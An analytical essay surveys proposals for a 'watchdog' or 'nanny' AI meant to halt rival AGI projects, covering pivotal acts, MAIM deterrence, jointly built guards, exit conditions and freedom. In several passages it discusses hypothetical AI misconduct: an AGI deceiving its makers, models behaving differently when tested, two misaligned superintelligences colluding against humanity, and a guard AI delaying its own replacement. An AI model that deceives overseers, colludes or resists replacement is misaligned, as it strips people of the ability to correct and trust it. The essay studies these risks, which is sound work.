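One commenter argued that a company's intentions would hardly matter once it had an aligned AGI, because the AGI would persuade the company to act alone or not, depending on whether that was a good idea. Competitors could predict this, so the company's stated plans shouldn't affect the race. But this assumes that competitors trust the AGI to be aligned and the company to take its advice, and a frightened competitor would doubt both. The argument is even weaker for a watchdog AI, which would enforce its mandate rather than advise people on whether the mandate was wise.

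### Emergency tools in other hands

Critch separates two ideas that others tend to treat as one. "Idea A" is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. "Idea B" is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build those tools. Critch supports Idea A because disabling particular machines is much better than using explosives or brainwashing the public. He rejects Idea B because of the harms above, and because an AGI running the operation could be deceiving its makers.

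Only an AGI developer could build a watchdog AI, which makes it harder to keep developers out of decisions about whom to stop. A government could commission the system and make those decisions itself, but the developer might have left itself a secret way to control it. The government would therefore need enough expertise to check the system thoroughly, and most governments would have to hire that expertise from the same few companies that could build it.

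### The AI immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everyone else. But he concludes that an act powerful enough to protect the world is too dangerous for any single actor to attempt, and that people should look for a way to reach the same result in smaller pieces.

His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet much more secure, including satellites and household devices. It also includes a network of emitters that can use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed all this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. The finished network might be identical if some companies designed the emitters and various states installed them on their own territory, but that would be a pivotal process.

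Critch thinks the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, since nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people who think like "villains" or keep alarming everyone else. He admits it involves very hard coordination problems, and doesn't predict that people will solve them. He asks readers to take for granted that the immune system would be enough.

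*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post from July 2025, expresses a similar hope that people could use aligned AI as a protective "wrapper" and rely less on pauses. It acknowledges, however, that an attacker needs only one weak point.

### Whether the immune system is any milder

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounds less frightening than his own only because it is vague. In the comments on Critch's second post, he asked how the people running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He described whoever ran the network as a world dictatorship, and asked how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are.

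This is a strong reply to the example, because a network that can destroy computers anywhere needs surveillance and force, whoever owns it. But the reply doesn't address Critch's point about fear. A country may tolerate emitters that its own army controls but go to war over emitters that a foreign laboratory owns.

Yudkowsky's questions are at least as hard to answer for a laboratory that burns all GPUs. To keep governments from making more GPUs, the laboratory would have to be able to defeat every army in the world, which would make it the dictatorship he was asking about.

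Other commenters discussed whether an AI could hack the immune system. One, who posts as anonymousaisafety and has spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought people overrate hacking and sketched a more secure design. Separate machines would inspect internet traffic and could send a central computer only one type of message, an alert in a fixed format. The central computer would have no other connection to the outside, and a person would review each alert before anyone acted on it. An attacker who took over an inspecting machine could raise a false alarm or hide a real danger, but couldn't take control of the whole system.

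The commenter was more worried about whether the detector would work at all, and doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" even describes a recognisable kind of behaviour. A detector with a high error rate might not be worth building even if nobody could hack it. And if the emitters are really a kind of missile, as the commenter suspected, a false alarm about a computer in China or Russia could start a war. Another participant laid out four possible kinds of detector, each with its own problem:

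| Detector | Problem |
|---|---|
| Imprecise and quick to act | It shuts down almost every computer |
| Imprecise and slow to act | A rogue AI can probably escape notice |
| Precise but never updated | Its makers have to get it right once, without seeing the AIs it will face |
| Precise and regularly updated | Attackers can target the people and software that produce the updates |

A superintelligent watchdog AI might be more precise, but its designers would still face the same choice. It belongs in the third row if its design is fixed and in the fourth if it improves itself, in which case the danger is that an upgrade changes its goals.

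### Whether to keep the option open

Rob Bensinger, who defended the term "pivotal act" in an earlier debate, welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but objected to the stigma he thought Critch was attaching to pivotal acts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act. If respectable people can't discuss such acts, nobody will have examined them carefully if the need arises, and someone may rush into a bad plan at the last minute.

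He also distinguished between two meanings of "safer". When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the chance that a faulty test would harm someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, extra steps and participants make an AI project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may make it too slow to prevent a disaster caused by someone else.

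Another commenter thought the stigma ran the other way on the forum they were using, where people tend to dismiss gradual and ordinary measures as unworkable. Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. The other commenter gave roughly the same figure for planned pivotal acts. They had read the same arguments but reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because Bensinger expected AGI to arrive as a sudden, powerful invention and the other commenter expected smoother change.

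Critch's posts leave some room for a compromise. He mainly objects to AI companies *intending* to shut down others, and to people joking about it in ways that frighten outsiders. University researchers could study what a pivotal act would require while frightening AI companies much less than a competitor would.

The two sides disagree about which route is more likely to work. Critch thinks a pivotal process would be safer and easier. One of his critics thinks aiming to act alone makes success at least a hundred times more likely, even after allowing for how others would react. As a rough illustration, suppose everyone dies unless somebody stops the dangerous projects, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster before anybody can. Suppose also that a laboratory's plan to act alone makes everyone hurry, which raises that chance to 40%, and that the act has a 30% chance of working if the laboratory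 gets that far. Acting alone then gives an 18% chance of survival (60% × 30%). A pivotal process that leaves the risk of early disaster at 20% does better if its chance of working is above 22.5%.

If the process has only a 3% chance of working, the laboratory's plan would have to raise the chance of an early disaster to 92% before the process became the better choice. So the harms Critch describes can decide which route is better if the two are about equally likely to work, but not if one is far more feasible. His critics mostly think acting alone is far more feasible. They haven't shown this, because they haven't described an act that a company could carry out and then defend against every government.

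### How rival states might react

If a government builds the watchdog AI, its rivals can sabotage the project as well as speed up their own work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would resort to sabotage. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

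Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state whether it succeeds or fails. The rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A threatened state would therefore interfere, starting with spying and covert sabotage. If that didn't work, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. They think every major power knows, or soon will, that its rivals can do this, so none will make an open bid for superintelligence. A data centre buried for protection would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, take three to five times as long to build, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

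They contrast MAIM with a pivotal act because it relies on capabilities that states already have and is meant to discourage both dangerous projects and escalation. It is also a kind of pivotal process, although an unfriendly one, in which several states together prevent a superintelligence without any of them having to build one.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country can retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from a successful one is greater than

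V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any gain above about 112. If submarines and hidden missiles cut that chance to 10%, the gain has to be above 9,010. Secure weapons therefore give both sides a good reason to wait.

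In a race to AGI, waiting is much less safe. The model assumes that the winner dominates completely if it can control its AI, so the loser can't retaliate. If the winner can't control it, both suffer the same disaster. MAIM is meant to restore deterrence by having rivals retaliate before the project is finished. It can work only if they know how close the project is to completion.

### Whether states would carry out the threat

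In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the proposal worth preparing for but doubts that MAIM is already in force. For it to be in force, everyone would have to believe a superintelligence is coming, that a rival would attack a project to build one, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb, so governments would be tempted to pretend nothing was happening. Even a real threat could fail to deter the other side if they didn't believe it.

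Even successful sabotage may achieve little. Developers keep backups, and Mowshowitz isn't sure what a delay of a few months would be worth. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors. A country that secretly broke an understanding with its rivals would also have an enormous amount to gain. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects become very hard to sabotage, the only threat left is a missile strike, and a peace that depends on such threats is dangerously unstable.

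Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AIs were plainly improving themselves very quickly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make a crisis more likely to turn into war.

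The belief that superintelligence is science fiction seems to be fading. President Trump's remark to the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" could persuade a rival to take the race seriously. As leaders come to believe in superintelligence, MAIM becomes more credible, but so does the idea of racing to build it.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a project can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds it too dangerous. If each of five rivals independently had a 40% chance of detecting a dangerous project and acting against it, the chance that at least one would act would be 92%. But if each also had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one would attack the harmless project would be 23%. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states open their data centres to inspection, agree on which projects are acceptable,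 and build data centres far from cities.

### Winning and then stopping the others

A watchdog AI built by one country is close to the worst case for MAIM, because it has to be strong enough to stop every rival. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains why rivals might not let anyone finish it. He sees only four ways for a race to AGI to end:

- An agreement or an outside force stops it.
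- One side wins and then stops the others.
- The racers destroy one another's ability to continue.
- Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

A country that builds a watchdog AI alone would need some way to disable its rivals. Aguirre points out that building an obedient AGI first isn't enough, since the others will soon have one too. He argues that using military power means war, cyberattacks lead to war, and an AI persuasive enough to talk everyone into stopping is "magical thinking".

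The reaction of other powers is a bigger problem. They would see that the race could end only with them losing power, so they would try to steal or destroy the AI. They might start with small acts of sabotage, but the attacks would stop only when everyone had lost either the ability to race or the ability to attack, which would probably take a catastrophic war. Aguirre concludes that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting an immediate attack.

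The word "immediate" seems too strong, given the reasons for doubt that Rendall and colleagues list. But those reasons shouldn't reassure the builder of a watchdog AI much. Rivals might hesitate because they don't notice the project, don't believe in it, or can't tell what it is for, and their ignorance or disbelief would probably end when the system first stopped somebody's training run.

A promise that the AI will only block other superintelligences is unlikely to reassure rivals. They have to fear conquest if the builder can change the AI's orders, and if nobody can, they have to trust that a foreign company wrote a flawless mandate. Designers can reduce one fear only by increasing the other, unless they find a way to let rivals check the system themselves.

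### A watchdog AI built by rivals together

The obvious way for rivals to check the system is to build it together. Aguirre mentions proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which many countries would jointly control AGI development. He notes that no such institution exists or is on the way. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the MAIM standoff will eventually give way to slow development of a superintelligence under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. A watchdog AI built by the United States and China would need the same kind of cooperation, though neither proposal is for such a system.

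To trust it, each country would have to verify several separate things.

| What each side must verify | How it might do this | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The other side isn't secretly training a rival AI | Chip registers and inspections | A hidden site escapes notice |
| Training followed the agreed mandate | A joint team and complete shared records | The AI learns different goals anyway |
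| The other side hasn't given itself secret control | Each side examines the model separately | One side hides a flaw too well for the other to find |
| The system in use is the one both sides tested | Inspectors and tamper-evident equipment at every site | One side expels the inspectors |
| Neither side can redirect the system alone | Each side holds part of the controls | One side seizes the building |
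| The AI will keep to its mandate when nobody can stop it | Tests on weaker versions and close monitoring | The AI behaves well only while it is weak or under test |

The first check is much the same as the one needed for a treaty without a superintelligence. If it works well, the two countries may not need a watchdog AI. If it works badly, each will suspect the other of keeping a secret project as insurance. A joint watchdog AI is therefore most useful in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the countries can verify enough to build it together but expect that inspections alone will fail later.

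Secret control is a realistic worry. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI companies could announce that their models contain hidden weaknesses, whether or not this is true, to discourage thieves from using the models. A joint project would have to rule out such weaknesses, but neither side could easily prove that it hadn't planted any. One partial answer is to let each side inspect the code and data, then have both repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on their own computers to see whether the results match.

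Two countries also can't settle disagreements by majority vote. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, but if either country can use the switch alone, the one that wants to resume the race can turn the watchdog off. If both have to agree, one country can block the shutdown of a faulty system that favours it. In the early years, a switch that either side can use is probably better, because both sides would at least know when the other had used it. After a watchdog had blocked rivals for decades, however, people would be less prepared for a sudden restart of the race.

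MAIM could help protect the project during construction. If each country could wreck the joint data centre, neither would gain much by trying to seize it. But a watchdog AI must be able to survive attacks to stop determined rivals, so this protection disappears around the time the system starts work. Both countries would have to give up their last means of resistance at the same time, before seeing how the AI behaves without restraint.

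Other countries, including nuclear powers such as Russia and India, might see a watchdog AI run by the United States and China as a monopoly shared by two countries. The founders could offer them inspection rights, a share of the benefits and some say over amendments. Each new member would make sabotage less likely, but would also give another government a chance to steal the design or block a repair.

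### When the two sides' AIs design it

The AI 2027 forecast, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes how a joint project could satisfy both governments and still fail. In one of its endings, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligent AI that is secretly misaligned. The two AIs arrange a peace between the countries and design a new AI to uphold it. Both governments accept the new AI as a fair compromise, but it upholds a bargain between the two AIs in which people have no real part.

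This story is not evidence, but it shows a weakness in the reasoning behind joint construction. Each country expects the other to be suspicious, and hopes that a system which passes both sets of checks will be safe for everyone. This guards against flaws that favour one country, but not against a flaw that harms both if only AIs that benefit from it can find it, and every row of the table except the last could then look fine.

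If American and Chinese developers train their models in similar ways, the models could share the same mistaken goals and approve a design for the same bad reasons, even without secretly coordinating. Tests might not reveal this, because advanced models often recognise when they are being tested and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, sometimes change their behaviour.

The two governments could reduce the danger by having people write the mandate and the training plan, and by using AIs only for work that people or simple programs can check. They could also use older, weaker models as inspectors, which would be less able to coordinate a deception. These limits would be hard to maintain. Hendrycks and colleagues want AIs to inspect data centres because a human inspector might learn secrets and leak them, so each restriction on AI inspectors would bring back some of the distrust that the AIs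 were meant to remove.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow the process of AIs developing better AIs. Neither country would accept that delay if it thought the other was racing ahead elsewhere. A joint watchdog AI is therefore a poor way to end a race already under way. The two countries would first have to stop racing through some other agreement, and keep to it until people understand what they are building.

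## Using the time gained and ending the arrangement

Supporters usually defend a watchdog AI as a way to gain time. They disagree about what people should do with that time, so they also disagree about how long the delay should last and what should end it.

### Three uses for the delay

Alignment research is the most obvious use of the time, and the only one with even a rough end point. Once researchers can build a superintelligence they have good reason to trust, this reason for waiting disappears. But a guard that works may slow the research by making it seem less urgent. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have led people to act as if deterrence will never fail. After thirty years without an AI disaster, few governments might still want to pay for alignment research.

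Some writers would use the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that smarter people will make fewer mistakes with AI. Altering embryos would be slow, because each generation takes about twenty years to grow up, so two centuries would allow only about ten rounds. Human minds running as software could improve much faster. Either method could also change what people want.

The third use is a "long reflection", a period in which people who are safe from extinction work out what kind of future they want. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* grew out of an attempt to write something like a constitution for a world government. Neyman came to think that later generations, advised by AIs far smarter than he is, could settle those questions, and that the urgent task was to get humanity safely to that point.

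Moral and political deliberation may never reach a natural end, since people could still disagree about ethics after 500 years. Deliberation also needs more than peace. One commenter on Neyman's post worries that a country could use AI propaganda to disrupt a rival's culture. The night watchman could intervene, but it would need a rule for identifying illegitimate persuasion, which is much harder to define than invasion. A slightly wrong definition could permanently entrench some opinions. The same commenter fears that people may gradually lose influence as AIs take over more work, although enforced peace might help by reducing the pressure on states to compete.

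### Pressure from inside the group in charge

Cederborg, in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, argues that a limited AI might not provide much time even under very generous assumptions. The argument assumes that the AI has permanently removed the threat from every competitor, keeps everyone calm and sane, and ensures that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its makers choose, so that people only have to choose the goal.

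1. A group of people make themselves more intelligent in stages. As a precaution, they try each new method on only a quarter of the group.
2. They build the limited AI, which turns them into software and gives them unlimited time to think. By majority vote, they can launch a sovereign AI or take away a member's right to vote.
3. They already have a popular design for the sovereign. Nobody has found a serious problem with it, and they plan to study it in depth before deciding.
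4. The members who received the latest enhancement realise that it has changed their values. The others could discover this at any time and take away their votes.
5. Those members now have a reason to hurry, because they can influence the details of the sovereign only if the group launches it soon. They are the most capable people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can also say, truthfully, that the next round of enhancement might produce a powerful mind that hides alien values.
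6. The group launches the sovereign. It does exactly what its makers designed it to do, and the design has a flaw that nobody had time to find.

Cederborg argues that the last step is plausible even for such intelligent people, because achieving a goal and judging whether it is a good one take different skills. Engineers who can put a man on the moon can't necessarily predict what the project will do to society.

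Cederborg's main evidence is a flaw in the "parliamentarian" version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the most influence to those who want to hurt everyone else as much as possible, presumably because everybody else would concede a great deal to stop them. The proposal was fairly prominent, yet the flaw went unnoticed for years.

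Cederborg admits that every added detail makes the story less likely, and offers it only to show that such a path exists. A second version needs no enhanced humans. Suppose the guard will allow a sovereign AI if two thirds of voters approve. The majority is large enough to approve its preferred design, but a minority with different values grows every year. If the majority starts at 70% and shrinks by half a percentage point a year, it will fall below two thirds in about seven years, even if the guard could hold off every outside rival for two centuries.

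The majority's decision depends largely on how much it dislikes the future its opponents would choose. Suppose launching now carries a 15% risk of disaster, and waiting twenty years would reduce this to 3% but leave the majority only a 40% chance of still being the side that chooses. If the majority values disaster at 0, its own future at 1 and its opponents' future at 0.5, launching now is worth 0.85 and waiting is worth about 0.68. It will wait only if it values its opponents' future at 0.79 or more. One way to reduce the pressure to launch early is therefore to guarantee the losing side an outcome it would find acceptable.

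Most of the replies to Cederborg's post concern its original title, which called the limited AI a "pivotal act AI". johnswentworth objected that an act that doesn't gain ample time isn't pivotal. Martin Randall replied that the fifty researchers running as software in Arbital's example might also fail to solve alignment. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because the old one implied that launching the limited AI had been a good thing. Another commenter added that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. These points about the title don't weaken the post's argument about internal pressure.

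In the discussion, Cederborg also described a milder case in which nearly every available design is good and the voters take hidden flaws seriously. One design adds up everyone's preferences in a way that leads the AI to persuade people, very gently and over a few dozen generations, to let humanity die out. The builders include a "last judge", a simulated mind that can veto the result, but it is too anxious to object when everybody seems happy.

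A guard could block any successor for, say, thirty years, however people voted. This would stop the members in the first story from rushing, since they couldn't launch early. But voters would have to be unable to change this rule, and the pressure to rush would return near the end of the thirty years if the leading side expected to lose its majority soon afterwards. Cederborg proposes starting now to analyse possible goals. This work can reduce the danger even if it never finds a good goal, because explaining what is wrong with a bad one may keep people from choosing it.

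### Two ways out

TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg write that a nanny AI's delay could end after a set time, end when certain conditions are met, or never end. Goertzel's AI Nanny has a time limit, while Neyman's night watchman continues until the major powers agree to retire it.

| | Goertzel's handover | Neyman's retirement |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the arrangement | A deadline of 200 years | A consensus of the major powers |
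| What happens if people can't agree | The AI Nanny hands over anyway | The night watchman stays |
| What replaces it | A more intelligent AI | Whatever people choose, perhaps a world government |
| Main danger | It hands over before anyone has a safe successor | It never leaves |

Goertzel says he has no idea what would happen after 200 years and that this is "the whole point", because people would by then understand their options much better. If they still couldn't build a safe successor, they might launch the AI Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it is too late to undo it.

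In the comments on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a forum post about Goertzel's essay, the user jimrandomh pointed out a conflict between two of the AI Nanny's goals. It must block technologies that threaten it, but it must also hand control to a more intelligent AI, which is itself such a technology and has to be researched and tested beforehand. Carl Shulman suggested that Goertzel probably meant to ban only unauthorised or unsupervised work. That resolves the contradiction, but it lets whoever authorises the work control whether the AI Nanny can be replaced. If the AI Nanny has that role, it can delay its own replacement by rejecting every candidate as unsafe, and those judgements may often be correct.

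jimrandomh pointed out that an AI that never rewrites itself can still drift from its original purpose as the world changes and its definitions stop fitting. After two centuries, "cede control" and "a more intelligent AI" may not mean what they did at the start. By then, people may also trust the AI Nanny so much that they no longer object to anything it does.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, doubted that a temporary measure would end. Britain's present income tax began as a temporary measure in 1842 and still expires every year, but Parliament renews it each time. The comparison is a stronger objection to Neyman's plan than to Goertzel's, because an AI that kept to its deadline would stop without anyone's approval. But people who had come to depend on the AI could relaunch it, just as Parliament renews a tax it has come to depend on.

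Under Neyman's plan, a single major power could keep the night watchman in place. A declining power would have good reason to do so, since the night watchman would protect it from rising neighbours. Neyman mentions that countries might next form a world government, much as the American states formed a union. But the American states negotiated without a guard that had already fixed what each would keep if the talks failed.

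### How a ban on war changes the negotiations

A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that if a guard bans war, something else has to serve as the last resort when talks fail. How much each side can demand then depends partly on what it would get without a deal.

Suppose two countries are dividing a resource in space worth 100 units. Country A is stronger and would win a war 70% of the time, but a war would cause each side losses worth 10 units. Country B has fewer weapons but better rockets, and has already occupied more of the resource. If they reach a deal, they split equally the total gain over what each would get without one.

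| If the talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | Likely deal (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 60 | 20 | 70 / 30 |
| The guard bans war and nobody may use the resource | 0 | 0 | 50 / 50 |
| The guard bans war and each side keeps what it has occupied | 10 | 60 | 25 / 75 |

The guard takes no part in these talks, but its rule about failed negotiations changes A's share from 70 to 25. So even a guard that only keeps the peace influences the settlement it was supposed to leave open. No rule is neutral, because even doing nothing about a disputed claim favours whoever already holds what is being claimed.

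Country A can work this out in advance. The commenter expects major powers to object to any version of the night watchman that leaves them worse off than they would have been without one. They may still find a compromise if everybody values peace enough. But to reach it, they might have to settle the hardest questions about space and territory before the night watchman exists, whereas Neyman planned to leave those questions to wiser people later.

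The same problem arises inside countries. Another commenter asks who could intervene if a government began to kill a regional minority and the minority tried to secede. Neyman's mandate covers genocide, but it would still need a rule on whether the region may become independent. Protecting existing borders would strengthen every government against its separatists, while protecting secession could break up states. Either rule would settle a political question for as long as the night watchman lasts.

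### What people give up while they wait

Some objections to life under a watchdog AI apply to any system that can hold back AI development, including a treaty. Others depend on whether people can correct the watchdog.

| Objection | Guard that people can correct | Guard that nobody can correct | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose the benefits of more advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement needs worldwide surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes, though at first mainly of chips |
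| People rush to choose the next AI | Yes | Only if its rules allow a successor | Yes, if members can vote to resume |
| The drafters' mistakes become permanent | Only if whoever holds the controls refuses to fix them | Yes | Less likely, since states can renegotiate or leave |
| People permanently lose self-government | Yes, if a small group keeps the controls | Yes, within its mandate and perhaps beyond it | Unlikely from the treaty alone |

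One drawback of delay is that a trustworthy superintelligence might be able to prevent most deaths. A little over 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose a superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, but one built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. For people alive now, the best delay is then about ten years. After that, another year of research would save fewer of them than would die during that year.

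If the death rate fell by 90% during the delay, the best length would rise to about 32 years. This is a good argument for allowing advanced medicine below the ceiling, or for giving the guard a duty to abolish disease, as the AI Nanny has. The calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that the guard is harmless. Anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a longer wait, but a 200-year term is hard to justify by the interests of people alive at its start unless they can expect to live to its end.

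A ceiling also leaves some dangers in place. Reistad, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a stable totalitarian state needs only complete surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security, and that all three are possible with weaker AI than a superintelligence that could cause extinction. If so, a watchdog AI or a treaty could keep every laboratory well short of superintelligence while dictators used permitted systems to make themselves impossible to remove. Neyman's mandate is meant to prevent this, but a mandate that covered only rival superintelligences would not prevent it.

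The guard's own surveillance could help such a dictator. One commenter on Neyman's post proposes AI investigators that search for and report on only self-replicating weapons, then have their memories wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. Another replies that people would have no reason to believe in this restriction, and that even a system that kept to it would set a tempting precedent. Independent inspection of the investigators might answer the first objection, but it wouldn't answer the second, because a future government could keep the sensors and use them to search for other things.

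Whoever writes the mandate could also entrench their own power. Goertzel considers whether the developers might secretly program the AI Nanny to obey only them. He replies that the risk of being captured and tortured for the password, probably by anyone who suspected them, should discourage the developers, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the danger. A national project has little openness or outside control, and Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

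One commenter would prefer several night watchmen with separate territories, so that people could escape bad rules by moving to a territory whose rules suited them. The commenter expects some of these watchmen to be lax about AI development and sees this as an advantage. But a single lax territory could defeat the purpose of a system meant to stop every dangerous project.

### Whether a benevolent guard leaves people free

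The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in your choices, whether or not they use it. A horse isn't free just because its rider lets it wander, since the rider can pull on the reins at any time. On his view, people could be unfree even under a guard that never abuses its position and interferes with almost nobody, whereas the usual view counts people as free if they can do as they like.

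A law can interfere with people without being arbitrary, and so be compatible with their freedom, if they can contest it and the government has to take account of their interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, adds that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even a kind one would dominate everyone, as a good owner dominates pets. Sparrow considers an AI designed to be unable to want to harm people, but doubts that anyone could build one, and warns that any mistake in its motives would be more dangerous if they were fixed.

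He also expects people to pander to such an AI, as dogs do to their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it will react. This would be especially harmful during a long reflection, because people who know the guard can overrule them may discuss only the futures they expect it to permit.

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. He says that if Sparrow's argument works, it also shows that people shouldn't want a perfectly good God to exist, since God could interfere in their choices and nobody could overthrow God. Anyone who finds that conclusion hard to accept has to reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free.

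Luck imagines that new technologies corrupt humanity, which then decides to destroy any alien civilization that might threaten its life of luxury. An AI that could never act against people's interests would let this happen, while one that dominated them could prevent it. He concludes that people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. He compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents have to dominate their children to some extent to care for them properly, though he doesn't claim that adults are like children. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* makes the related point that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always bad.

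Luck's argument succeeds against the idea that domination is always unacceptable, but it depends on the AI interfering only when that is right. He isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet this condition. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call his approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. In their October 2026 paper on the AI race, Rendall and colleagues write that philosophers dispute whether highly intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that a superintelligence might recognise these insights but not act on them. They also expect states to demand AIs that serve their own interests rather than humanity's.

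The argument applies less well to a watchdog AI than to a sovereign. Luck's ideal AI weighs each interference against the freedom it takes away, whereas a watchdog AI enforces a mandate, and its designers deliberately keep it from acting on its own view of what is right. It might stop humanity's attack on the aliens only if its mandate covered such attacks.

Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, so a narrow mandate can reduce it. A guard that could interfere only with large training runs would dominate people much less than one that could interfere with anything, and few people would mind losing the freedom to build a superintelligence. But this depends on what the guard is *able* to do. If it is strong enough to defeat every army, a promise to watch only data centres doesn't make people much freer in Pettit's sense.

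If the guard can be corrected, the risk of domination shifts to whoever holds the controls. A single government holding them would dominate everyone else through the guard. If the controls are widely shared and people can use them in practice, the domination largely disappears, but so does some of the protection against capture. A guard that nobody can correct dominates later generations in particular because, unlike the people who approved its mandate, those born fifty years later would have had no say in its rules and could not contest or repeal them.

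A treaty involves less domination, because citizens can replace the governments that signed it and governments can withdraw. But it doesn't remove domination altogether. Under MIRI's draft, smaller countries could argue about the rules but couldn't change them unless both the United States and China agreed.
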